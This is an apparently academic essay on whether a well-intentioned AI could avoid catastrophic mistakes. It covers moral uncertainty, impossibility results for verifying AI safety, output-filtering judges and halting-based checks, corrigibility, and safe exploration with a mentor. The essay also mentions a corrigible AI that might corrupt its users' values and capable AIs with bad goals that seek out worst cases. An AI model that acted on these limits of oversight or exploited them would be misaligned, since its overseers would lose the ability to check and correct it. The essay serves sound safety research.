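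Whether an AI can avoid risky experiments depends partly on its rivals. Christiano points out that an AI without competitors would not need to run them. It could wait and study the question until it knew more. With competitors, an AI that waits may lose to one that does not. The Manhattan Project's scientists faced similar pressure because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Compton told Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind, yet he let the work continue once he thought the risk was low enough.

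RHIC and the LHC fit less well. Nobody's survival depended on building them, and physicists ran them because they wanted the results and judged the danger negligible. An AI with no rivals could make the same judgement and be wrong. Christiano's claim holds as a claim about what an AI would *need* to do, but removing the competition helps only if the AI uses the extra time to be careful.

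## The moral premise: catastrophes that follow from moral error

The people who argued about whether colliders could destroy the Earth all agreed that it would be bad if they did. Their uncertainty was about physics, whereas the third premise of Christiano's argument is that some actions, such as running the computations in the simulation case, would be catastrophic because of moral facts that an agent may not know.

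### What the agent would have to know

What this premise requires depends on what moral facts are. If moral realism is true, in the sense that the basic moral facts don't depend on anyone's attitudes, everyone could be wrong about a moral question and stay wrong however long they thought about it. An AI that understood every human value perfectly might still not know the moral facts it needed.

Evolution strengthens this worry. In an example from *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024), you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that natural selection has done something similar to our values. It favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, and there is no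 reason to think that knowing independent moral truths would have helped. If she is right about this and moral realism is nevertheless true, an AI cannot learn the moral facts from people, because people don't know them. Dale and Saad call such arguments extremely controversial, and some critics reply that the same reasoning would discredit many other beliefs.

Street herself concludes that moral facts depend on us, and are whatever a certain procedure would construct from people's actual moral attitudes. A closely related view identifies them with what people would value after enough reflection. The premise still holds on views like these, since nobody has finished reflecting, but the missing facts are facts about people. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks this would make an AI's task easier, because one can check what people would care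 about in given conditions. This is true only up to a point, because people might reach different conclusions depending on how long they reflect and which arguments they hear first, and no survey could show which way of reflecting is right.

Other philosophers deny that there are any moral facts. If they are right, the premise is false as worded, because the agent has nothing to be ignorant of. The danger remains, though, because people who deny moral facts still hate torture, and an AI could still torture minds that its operators would have badly wanted to spare. Christiano's later wording, which mentions facts about "our preferences", covers this case. The danger disappears only if an AI can do no wrong when it acts on the attitudes people have now. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, rejects that idea because it implies that a sincere Nazi made no mistake.

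### Reasons to expect a large moral error

Williams thinks his own society is probably doing something dreadful without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious wrongdoing that involves much of society and has a very large number of victims, roughly a million a year. His examples are slavery and the Holocaust. Unlike the catastrophes in Christiano's argument, a moral catastrophe in this sense can end, though the deaths it causes are permanent.

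Williams's first argument is inductive. Almost every society has oppressed people for their race, sex or religion, exploited foreigners or tortured prisoners, and many of those responsible sincerely thought they were doing right. The Romans considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams sees no reason to believe that ours is the first generation to get everything right. He adds that the first generation to do so would probably have parents who were nearly right, whereas his own parents grew up taking racial segregation for granted.

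Williams admits that he is no historian and is going by his own impression. One might also object that he judges past societies by present values, and that every generation would condemn its ancestors even if values merely drifted without progress. Even so, if there are moral facts, societies that contradict each other about slavery cannot all be right, so some must have been badly wrong whichever side was correct.

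His other argument relies on probability rather than history. Suppose we are 95 per cent confident that legal abortion is not a moral catastrophe, equally confident that high rates of imprisonment are not, and so on for 15 independent questions. The chance that we are right about all of them is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent, so we are more likely than not to be catastrophically wrong about at least one.

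The result depends heavily on how the questions are related. Some errors exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and punishing them too leniently. If all 15 errors excluded each other, the chance of at least one would be the sum of their probabilities, 75 per cent. If making one error meant making them all, it would be only 5 per cent. Williams stresses the errors that exclude each other, but others surely go together. Someone who wrongly dismisses the interests of pigs is probably wrong about hens too. Still, Williams thinks a full list would have far more than 15 entries, and that some of them should be given a probability much higher than 5 per cent.

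Many of the possible errors concern who can suffer. Williams notes that Americans slaughter about a hundred million pigs a year. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, this is as bad as killing a million people a year. His strangest example is the corpus callosum, the nerves that connect the two halves of the brain. People assume it joins the halves into a single mind, but if it instead lets a mind in one half give orders to a second mind in the other, America has 300 million unrecognized slaves.

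The simulation case involves the same two uncertainties as the pig case. It may be unclear whether the simulated people feel anything, and watching them won't settle the question, because the AI built them to behave as people do. Even a complete theory of consciousness would leave open how much a faint or very brief experience matters.

### How much value an error could cost

A moral error might also lose much of the value the world could have had, without making anybody miserable or even bothering them. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are happy, free and at peace, with very little suffering among animals or digital minds. They argue that even this world might fall far short of what was possible. If extra happy lives make the world better, its population might be much too small. Its people might have banned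 the most valuable experiences because they seemed unnatural, or pursued pleasure when knowledge and friendship mattered more.

To show how one flaw could undo many successes, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as a product of independent factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth only (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03, because each factor averages a half. A future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48, and only about 1.5 per cent of futures are worth at least half that much.

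The argument depends almost entirely on multiplying the factors. A future that scores 1 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth is worth 0.05 if we multiply the scores but 0.81 if we average them. Multiplying makes sense for some factors, since a vast population is worth little if the lives in it are barely worth living. It is less convincing for happiness and diversity. A world of happy people who are all very alike may be disappointing, but it doesn't seem close to worthless.

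Moorhouse and MacAskill define the value of a future using gambles. A future is less than half as good as the best feasible one if a 50% chance of the best and a 50% chance of extinction would be better than having that future for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that their view is not intuitively obvious, and many people would refuse to stake the common-sense utopia on a coin toss. They reply that it's hard to find a plausible moral theory that justifies the refusal. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a paradise that fills only the Milky Way achieves one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If value has an upper limit, a smaller civilisation might get near it. But on most theories of this kind, even a tiny proportion of suffering in an enormous civilisation would spoil the result.

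This supports the moral premise only if losing a possible good counts as a catastrophe. Christiano seems willing to count it as one, since his list of errors in the 2018 thread included an AI that leaves half the value of the universe unrealised. But a happy world that could have been far better is not a catastrophe in the sense of a great and irreparable harm. A world that mistreats billions of digital minds would be, and Moorhouse and MacAskill consider that danger too.

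### Whether an AI could find the answers

An AI might, of course, turn out to be better at moral philosophy than people are. Wei Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, warned against counting on this. He thought that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right, and he listed five ways in which that might happen:

1. People solve the important problems first and program the answers into the AI.
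2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that understanding into the AI. Wei Dai calls this solving metaphilosophy.
3. The AI learns to do philosophy from people, or simulates people doing it.
4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress before colonising space, and people spend thousands or millions of years working on the problems.
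5. AIs remain corrigible, enough of their users care about philosophy, and ignorance does no lasting damage before those users find the answers.

He found it hard to see how any of these could happen without something going wrong, given competition, the difficulty of getting everyone to cooperate, and how easily people's own values go astray.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had most hope for corrigible AIs. Wei Dai objected that such an AI might corrupt its users' values, either because someone wanted it to or by accident, since even its questions might change their minds for the worse. Shah replied that overseers who knew about the danger could tell the AI to avoid it. The AI could hold back questions that might be risky until it had helped the overseers work out which ones were. More generally, he thought that people could solve metaphilosophy more easily with a corrigible AI's help.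 Wei Dai answered that if people had made little progress on metaphilosophy by then, the AI probably couldn't help much, though it would still speed up technology. Shah removed his optimistic remark from the newsletter he was writing because he had no good arguments for it, but he remained optimistic.

Another commenter, William_S, asked whether a pretty good future needs as much philosophy as the best possible one. The question matters a lot for Christiano's premise, which is about avoiding catastrophe. Wei Dai granted a significant chance that the problems would be easy enough for a pretty good future, but he didn't think anyone should rely on it.

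In 2025 Wei Dai wrote about people who are too confident in their own theories of what morality is. In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* he recalls a cryptography internship in which his boss asked him to break a random number generator that someone in another department had invented for a product. The inventor had ignored the standard advice, which is to assume that an amateur's scheme is insecure and to use one that has survived many attempts to break it. Wei Dai would apply the same caution to anyone who wants to build an important system on a new theory of ethics. But cryptographers have well-tested schemes to choose from, while no theory of ethics has survived criticism in the same way. In a 2026 interview with Forethought, the research group where Moorhouse works, he discussed whether AI's wisdom must lag dangerously behind its ability in coding, mathematics and science.

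Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, and puts the odds at about 60 per cent that people could in principle build AIs that answer important moral questions correctly. He suggests, among other things, that philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, and that the best of those AIs grade the next generation. This could work because people can usually recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Another proposal, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is to train several AIs to weigh evidence in different ways, find out which do best on questions with checkable answers, and trust those AIs on questions nobody can check.

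Bentham's Bulldog admits that both plans could fail. An ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree, and careful reasoning from bad starting points may only make the errors more consistent. According to the notes for another Forethought podcast, Moorhouse doubts that repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. The notes also mention the risk that people would reject moral conclusions that seemed weird, and so get stuck with mediocre ones.

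### How ethics differs from physics

Wei Dai expects philosophy to fall behind mainly because science has ground truths. A failed prediction can expose a false theory in physics, even if good data are scarce, but no experiment can test the claim that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Shah agreed that this makes it safer to use machine learning directly on technology than on philosophy, though he wasn't sure the difference would remain if AIs instead helped people to reason.

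Ethics also has no counterpart to the cosmic-ray argument, because the long survival of a practice is not evidence that it is harmless. Slavery lasted for thousands of years. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the wrongness of such practices was often not obvious even to their victims. Contentment is also poor evidence, because a future society could engineer its members to be satisfied with almost anything.

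An AI therefore can't guard against moral error by declining anything without a close precedent, which was the most helpful protection against unknown physics. An AI in ancient Rome that relied on precedent would have approved of slavery. Unlike an undiscovered heavy particle, an undiscovered moral fact may also make a large difference to everyday life. For example, a mistake about whether animals matter affects every farm.

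Moral beliefs can be tested to some extent. Victims complain, arguments expose inconsistencies, and many moral judgements rest partly on facts that scientists can check. Williams gives the example of discovering that dolphins are self-aware and that certain fishing nets kill them. But simulated minds may be unable to complain, especially if their maker gave them no way to.

### Acting without the moral truth

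An agent may not need to know the moral truth to avoid a moral catastrophe. In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor who can treat a patient's minor skin complaint with one of three drugs. Drug A would partly relieve it. Of drugs B and C, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. She should clearly prescribe drug A, even though she knows it isn't the best treatment.

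Moral uncertainty can give a choice the same structure. Suppose an AI has to decide whether a society should create billions of digital minds. It knows that they would be conscious and would soon outnumber humans, but it is unsure which of two moral theories is right. On the equality theory, digital minds have the same claims as people, so owning them would be slavery. On the human-rule theory, human control over humanity's own future matters most, so humans must not let digital minds outvote them. The numbers below measure how bad each option is, with 0 for the best available and −500 or lower for a catastrophe.

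| Option | Equality theory | Human-rule theory |
|---|---:|---:|
| Create them as property | −1,000 | 0 |
| Create them as citizens | 0 | −1,000 |
| Create none for now | −10 | −10 |

Creating none for now is slightly bad under both theories because society goes without the benefits. Like drug A, it is certainly not the best option, but the AI can choose it and avoid a catastrophe without finding out which theory is true. So the moral premise is too strong if it means that every gap in moral knowledge is dangerous. The AI still needs enough moral knowledge to take both theories seriously and recognise how bad each option would be under each theory. Wei Dai's example of an AI that never suspects its user of objecting to mindcrime would fail here, because its table would have no column for that possibility.

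Now suppose the digital minds already exist and people own them. The AI can no longer prevent their creation, and if it waits another generation while it studies the question, they remain in servitude for that time.

| Option | Equality theory | Human-rule theory |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keep them as property | −1,000 | 0 |
| Make them citizens | 0 | −1,000 |
| Wait and study | −500 | −10 |

Every option is now catastrophic according to one of the theories. The AI still has to choose, and philosophers have proposed several rules for how to choose.

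In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord recommend treating moral doubt much like doubt about facts, where the theories allow it. The agent multiplies an option's value on each theory by its confidence in that theory, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose the AI is 60 per cent confident in the equality theory and 40 per cent confident in the human-rule theory. In both tables, property scores −600 and citizenship −400. Waiting scores −10 in the first table and −304 in the second, so the AI waits both times. In the second case, waiting carries a 60 per cent chance of catastrophe and citizenship only 40 per cent, but waiting still scores higher because the catastrophe it risks is half as bad.

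A simpler rule is to act on whichever theory seems most likely to be true. An AI that followed it would choose citizenship in both cases. In the first case it would accept a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe for a tiny gain, which is why MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject this rule.

Some moral theories only rank the options, without measuring how much better one is than another. The book recommends a voting method, the Borda rule, for these theories. Under each theory, an option gains a point for every option it beats and loses one for every option that beats it. The agent then adds up each option's scores, weighted by its confidence in each theory. If our AI knew only the rankings, citizenship would score 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, waiting 0, and property −0.4. The rankings are the same in both tables, so the AI would choose citizenship even when waiting was safe. It couldn't tell that waiting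 was almost as good as the best option on either theory.

Even when moral theories measure value, somebody has to put them on a common scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of three versions of utilitarianism, each with a one-third chance of being true. On one version, the common-sense utopia is worth a ten-thousandth of the best feasible future, and on the other two it is worth four-fifths. If extinction counts as 0 and the best future as 1 on every version, the utopia's average value is about 0.53. An AI should then refuse to exchange the utopia for a 45 per cent chance of the best future and a 55 per cent chance of extinction.

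But one of the versions that value the utopia highly also makes the worst feasible future 10,000 times as bad as the best is good. On the other two versions, the worst is only as bad as the best is good. If we instead set the worst future at −1 on every version, the value of the good futures on that version shrinks almost to zero, and the utopia is worth only about a 40 per cent chance of the best future. The AI should now accept the exchange, and with it a 55 per cent chance of extinction, even though its confidence in each version hasn't changed.

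It is hard to say how often real choices resemble the second table. Moorhouse and MacAskill think there is often no safe option in decisions about the long-term future, and Williams thinks the same about many present policies. A country can fight too many foreign wars or fail to rescue people from tyrants, though a middle course might sometimes be only mildly wrong on either view. Doing as little as possible isn't safe either, because it would violate any serious duty to help. Williams cites Bostrom's remark that delaying a cure for old age by a year would lead to more deaths than there are people in Canada.

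Williams proposes learning faster and keeping society flexible, so that people can stop a wrong soon after they recognise it. This offers some protection against errors nobody has thought of yet, which weighing a list of theories does not. But it works only if people discover the error while they can still do something about it.

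## What complete knowledge would still leave unsolved

An AI that knew every moral fact and every law of physics, and had good goals, could still fail to foresee the consequences of its actions.

### Foreseeing the consequences

The laws of physics describe how one state of the world leads to the next, so to predict the future the AI also needs to know the present state. In chaotic systems, a tiny error about the present grows until the prediction is useless. An example is a steel ball bouncing among round posts in a giant pinball machine. The posts are about 30 centimetres apart, and the radii of the ball and a post add up to 6 centimetres. If the ball hits a post slightly to one side of where the AI expects, it leaves at a slightly different angle, and by the next post it is about ten times as far off course. If the AI starts with an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the width of an atom,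 then after nine bounces the error is about 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁹ = 0.1 metres, and the AI can no longer predict which post the ball will hit next.

Measuring ten times as precisely would let the AI predict only one more bounce. Quantum mechanics also limits how precise any measurement can be. For a 100-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the limit is roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, so nobody could predict more than about sixteen bounces.

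Some things remain predictable despite chaos. A pinball stays inside the machine's walls however it bounces. Chaos prevents the AI from ruling out a catastrophe only when the catastrophe depends on unpredictable details. For example, if the AI seeds clouds to end a drought, it might cause a flood weeks later, and it can know only the odds beforehand.

Even if the AI knew the present state exactly, it might not have time to work out what follows. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but there are about 10⁴⁴ positions, according to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026). A machine that examined 10¹⁸ positions a second would need more than 200 million times the age of the universe to examine them all.

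The simulation case could present the same difficulty. Even if the AI has a complete theory of which computations suffer, it may have no quicker way to find out whether a program will ever perform one than to run the program, and by then any suffering will already have happened. Computer scientists call behaviour with no such shortcut irreducible, and *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues that any sufficiently expressive AI system will itself behave this way.

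People may also react to the AI's predictions in ways that make them false. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, describe a librarian whose catalogue records whether each book will ever have a sequel. One author decides to read his book's entry and do the opposite, so the entry will be wrong whatever the librarian writes. Forecasters can sometimes avoid this problem by choosing a number that allows for the reaction. If a forecast that *x* per cent of drivers will use a bridge leads 100 − *x* per cent to use it, a forecast of 50 per cent comes true. The librarian has no such middle option, because each entry must be yes or no. The AI could keep its prediction secret, but a clever rival might infer it from the AI's actions.

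Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) report in *Impossibility Results in AI* that nothing inside the universe can model the whole universe completely. This more general limit extends work by the physicist David Wolpert. It rules out perfect foresight, but an AI can decline a dangerous experiment without such a model.

### Rice's theorem

A theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 limits people's ability to check whether an AI is safe. It concerns yes-or-no questions about what programs do, such as "Does this program ever give a harmful command?" No algorithm can answer such a question correctly for every program unless the answer is the same for all programs. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it is longer than a thousand lines.

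No checker can always decide correctly whether a program is safe. If one could, an adversary could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, does something harmful if the checker approves it, and does nothing if the checker rejects it. The checker would be wrong about that program either way.

Particular programs can still be checked. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops is clearly harmless. A checker can also be completely reliable if it is allowed to answer "don't know", because it can then approve only the programs it proves safe. The drawback, which isn't catastrophic, is that it will fail to approve some safe programs.

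Strictly speaking, the theorem applies to machines with unlimited memory, which real computers don't have. But finite memory helps very little in practice, because a computer with only a million bits of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, too many for anyone to go through.

### A system that never makes a false claim

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that an AI system that can answer "don't know" cannot be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume that it is safe, and an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

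In the simplest version of the proof, A is an AI that judges whether programs eventually stop, and it always gives some answer. G is a program that runs A on G's own code. If A answers that G stops, G runs forever. If A answers anything else, G stops at once. If A is safe, it cannot answer that G stops, because G would then run forever and the answer would be false. So A answers something else, and G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and conclude that G stops, so a human can solve a problem that A can't.

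Retraining A to handle G doesn't solve the problem, since somebody can write a new G for the retrained system. Asking only whether a program stops within a limited time doesn't help either. For any number of steps T, there is a program that a human can quickly prove will not stop within T steps, but a safe A must answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost T steps itself. Panigrahy and Sharan also try a looser standard, which requires A to estimate the probability that a program stops to within 25 percentage points. If A always finishes running, there is still a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99 per cent, but for which A never gives an estimate.

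Unlike the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who used similar mathematics, Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human minds can do things no machine can. The human in their proof succeeds by assuming that A is safe, and a second AI that trusted A could do the same.

Safety here means never making a false claim, which is different from avoiding catastrophe. An AI that answers "don't know" about G harms nobody. An AI that never makes a false claim could still run the deadly experiment, as long as it claimed nothing about it. A weather forecaster who is wrong twice a week is harmless but unsafe by this definition. The definition of an AGI is also very strict, since failing one contrived puzzle disqualifies a system. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and that practical work may use other definitions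 of safety.

### Whether safe AIs are too rare to find

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. Yao assumes that the AI is flexible enough to produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a given number of inputs, and that it counts as safe only if it causes no catastrophe on any input. Yao also assumes that a higher error rate never means a lower risk, and that society tolerates less risk as AI becomes more capable.

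The geometric part of the argument concerns a neural network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each setting of *n* parameters is a point in *n*-dimensional space. Yao claims that for a common type of network the safe settings have zero volume in this space, just as a line on a sheet of paper has zero area. A setting chosen at random would then have zero probability of being safe. If we also assume that the safe settings form a set of dimension less than *n* − 1, training would almost certainly miss them too.

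Yao's proof that the set of safe networks has zero volume doesn't work. Yao gives each network a safety margin, which changes continuously with the parameters, and counts the network as safe if the margin reaches a threshold. The proof then assumes that an arbitrarily small change can push any safe network below the threshold. But suppose the threshold is 0.1 and a network has a margin of 0.3. Since the margin is continuous, a small enough change cannot lower it by 0.2, so all sufficiently close parameter settings are also safe, and together they have a positive volume. Another theorem extends the claim to AIs that are allowed some errors, but its proof wrongly assumes that every AI that meets a looser standard also meets a stricter one. Yao's own experiment is also evidence against the claim. Out of 50,000 simple policies chosen at random, 186 (0.372 per cent) fell below the hazard threshold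 of 1 per cent, whereas a set of zero volume would almost certainly have produced none.

Even if safe networks had zero volume, so that a random search would almost certainly miss them, engineers who knew what they were looking for might still be able to build one. A dart thrown at a number line will almost certainly not land exactly on 2, yet anyone can write down the number 2. Similarly, an engineer can set all the parameters in a network's last layer to zero, so that it gives the same output for every input. Such networks are easy to make, even though they have zero volume among all networks. But after engineers built a safe network, the slightest disturbance, such as a little further training, could make it unsafe.

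Yao's computational claim has a sounder basis. An AI can be built to act safely on an input exactly when a given logical formula is true for that input. If the formula has *m* variables, each either true or false, the AI is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^m combinations. Checking this is coNP-complete, which roughly means that a counterexample is easy to verify, but nobody knows a fast general way to show that none exists. The difficulty remains if we tolerate an error rate below 2^(−m), because even one unsafe input would exceed it.

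Yao thinks that society will demand error rates of at most one in a billion, and that any sufficiently complex system is intractable to check at that level. But 2^(−m) falls below one in a billion once *m* reaches 30, so the proof covers this tolerance only for formulas with 29 variables or fewer. A computer can try all 537 million combinations of values for 29 variables. For larger systems, about three billion random tests without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion.

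Random testing is seriously limited because testers need a way to recognise a failure without suffering its consequences, and they may never try the one input that matters. Yao argues that worst cases are the right concern for advanced AI, because a capable system with bad goals would search for them. That is a good reason to worry about AIs with bad goals, but it applies much less to the well-meaning AI in Christiano's argument.

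The statistical claim is that an AI cannot learn to avoid rare disasters because it would need too many examples. If one situation in a million leads to disaster, the AI needs about three million independent samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a single case. The claim assumes that the AI can learn about a disaster only by observing it. The physicists at Berkeley had never observed an atmosphere burning, but they calculated that the air would not ignite. An AI that knew all the laws of physics could do the same whenever the calculation was short enough.

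### The wider family of impossibility results

Brcic and Yampolskiy sort impossibility results into five groups: deduction, indistinguishability, induction, trade-offs and intractability. Rice's theorem is a limit on deduction, while chess is an example of intractability because we lack the computing power to solve it. Limits on induction arise because many theories fit any finite experience. An AI that already knew the laws of physics would escape most of the limits on induction.

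Even with complete knowledge of physics and morality, an AGI would be unable to distinguish between hidden states that produce the same observations. It may know everything about viruses in general and still be unable to tell from outside which of two sealed flasks contains one.

Trade-offs would also remain. Impossibility theorems in population ethics, the study of how to value worlds with different numbers of people, show that certain attractive moral principles cannot all be true. An AI with complete moral knowledge would know which principle to give up, but it would still have to give one up.

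Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the limits on deduction rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security, though they list several other results in their table as unproven or as holding only under narrow conditions. Yampolskiy has argued elsewhere that disaster will eventually happen because perfect safety is impossible, but that argument needs a further premise about how risk accumulates.

### Programs built to be checked

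Melo and colleagues accept that Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that can check whether any arbitrary AI is safe, but they argue that engineers don't have to build arbitrary AIs. Engineers could start with a few components they have proven safe and combine them only in ways that provably preserve safety. This method allows infinitely many different designs, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out because each system is proven safe by the way it is built.

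The proposal depends on programs that always halt. An ordinary neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of operations on each input. If the input is *L* bits long, engineers could in principle test all 2^L inputs. It takes less computation to add a second program, the judge, which examines every output before the network releases it and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. Nobody then has to understand the network. But an AI agent runs its network in a loop of acting and observing, which may never end. Melo and colleagues would therefore give the agent a step counter, or a penalty for continuing that eventually exceeds any possible reward.

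Gumbau Mezquita objects that this makes only one fixed system checkable. No algorithm can verify a safety property across all possible finite systems, or decide in general whether a self-modifying AI will still be safe after its next change. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be permanently certified as safe. That doesn't follow, because engineers can restrict how a system changes. A program that adds one more correct product to its multiplication table every day never stops changing, yet it is easy to prove that the table will never contain a wrong product. It is an open question whether engineers can find similar rules for an AGI without making it much less useful.

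Melo and colleagues say that halting makes safety checkable in principle, but does not ensure that the AI is safe or that the check is practical. They also assume that someone has already written a judge that recognises bad outputs, which is the harder problem. In the experiment case, the judge would have to recognise that an ordinary-looking instruction to a machine will destroy the world. Complete knowledge of physics would help only if the judge also knew the state of the equipment and could work out the result in time. The filter also needs a harmless output to fall back on, and an AI already running a computation full of minds might not have one.

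## Learning without an irreversible mistake

An AGI that starts out ignorant could still learn. People learn much of what they know about danger from mistakes, but this works only if somebody survives the mistake.

Suppose an AI faces two identical-looking buttons. One starts a machine that makes medicine, and the other kills everyone. The AI can find out which is which only by pressing one. If it does, it has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, however intelligent it is, because it has no evidence to reason from. If it presses neither, nobody gets the medicine.

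Small risks can also add up to a large one. Suppose there are 20 things the AI has never tried, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being fatal. If the AI tries them all, the chance that at least one is fatal is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. An AI that accepted each 1 per cent risk separately would have accepted an 18 per cent risk without ever considering it. With 100 untried actions, the total risk is about 63 per cent.

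### Traps

Much of the theory of how machines learn by trial and error comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action, observes what happens and receives a numerical reward. The agent must learn which actions bring the most reward. Researchers usually assume that the environment is ergodic, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other with the right actions. The agent can then safely try everything, because it can always come back and do better. Unlike a video game that restarts after every defeat, the real world is not ergodic.

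A trap is a state from which no later action can recover what the agent lost by entering it. The fatal button leads to a trap, but not every irreversible action does. Someone who moves to another country and can never return may be just as well off there. Whether a state is a trap therefore depends on what counts as a loss, as well as on the laws of physics.

### An agent that tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that an asymptotically optimal agent does badly in a world with traps. In every computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a program could calculate, such an agent will eventually do as well as any agent could from the position it is then in. This guarantee doesn't require the agent to avoid traps, because an agent that has fallen into one can still satisfy it by doing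 as well as possible from there.

The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, which Cohen and his co-authors call "No Heaven". Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the assumption is that no course of action keeps them close to 1 for ever. The agent may still get a reward of 1 sometimes, even infinitely often. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent.

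To see why, imagine that the agent has pressed a red button five times and never presses it again. There is a possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which a sixth press brings perfect rewards for ever. The agent would miss those rewards, so it would not be doing as well as it could in that environment. The guarantee covers that environment too, so the agent must press the button a sixth time. The same reasoning applies to every later press, and to any sequence of actions that the agent keeps getting the chance to carry out. If one of these sequences destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε each time, the chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The proof needs the No Heaven assumption because an agent that already had near-perfect rewards would lose almost nothing by ignoring the button.

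The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or with no recognisable chance of being destroyed. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. The term fits a capable agent in the real world, which can come to harm in so many ways that removing them all would take away most of its power to act. It would not fit a chess program, which could never destroy itself. The researchers point out that mental hospitals treat even a pen as something a patient could use for self-destruction.

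The theorem applies equally to an event such as igniting the atmosphere. People would be delighted if the agent lost the ability to cause this, and engineers might arrange that by locking the laboratory. But if the agent keeps getting opportunities, it will eventually ignite the atmosphere.

An AGI does not need a guarantee of optimal behaviour, however. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing out on flying. He was right to give up that guarantee.

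An agent that weighs possible gains by their probability can make the same choice. In an example from the paper, one lever always gives a reward of 0.5. A second lever gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 every time after that, but there is an even chance that the date never comes. The agent values a reward 10 per cent less for each step it has to wait. At the start, the second lever has a one in four chance of already giving 1, so trying it once raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it again at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102 in 103. Another try would then bring the expected value below 0.46, so the agent should never try that lever again.

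This agent stops exploring because it no longer expects to gain much, which isn't the same as recognising danger. If its initial beliefs assigned a low probability to a deadly mechanism, it would run the fatal experiment once the results looked valuable enough.

### Asking a mentor

The agent can choose safely between the two buttons if it can ask someone who knows which is which. Several researchers have therefore given the agent a mentor, a supervisor it can ask what to do. The agent should also need the mentor less and less, since otherwise the mentor would keep making most of the decisions.

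Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied how far this can go. In their model, the agent faces a series of situations and either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor. The payoff of each choice is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step, if none has happened before. To get the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, one multiplies the payoffs:

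P(no catastrophe in T steps) = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Learning theory normally adds payoffs up instead, which can be badly misleading. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 on each of 1,000 steps has an excellent average, but its chance of avoiding disaster throughout is only about 37 per cent. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never sees its payoffs, because in real life one can observe whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

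Those answers would be useless if the agent could learn nothing from them about other situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore assume "local generalisation". If the mentor's action was right in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one, and the extra risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

Even with this assumption, an agent that asks questions less and less often can be almost certain to fail. Suppose that every situation is a point on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 equal stretches. In each stretch, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a tiny risk of catastrophe, which rises to 1 in 20,000 in the middle of the stretch. Which action is safe varies randomly between stretches. A mentor who knows the right action everywhere will never cause a catastrophe. An agent that faces a million random situations and asks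 1,000 questions can learn about at most 1,000 stretches. In the other 9,000 it has to guess, and it will be wrong in about half of them. It will make about 450,000 slightly dangerous choices, and its chance of surviving them all is roughly 1 in 77,000.

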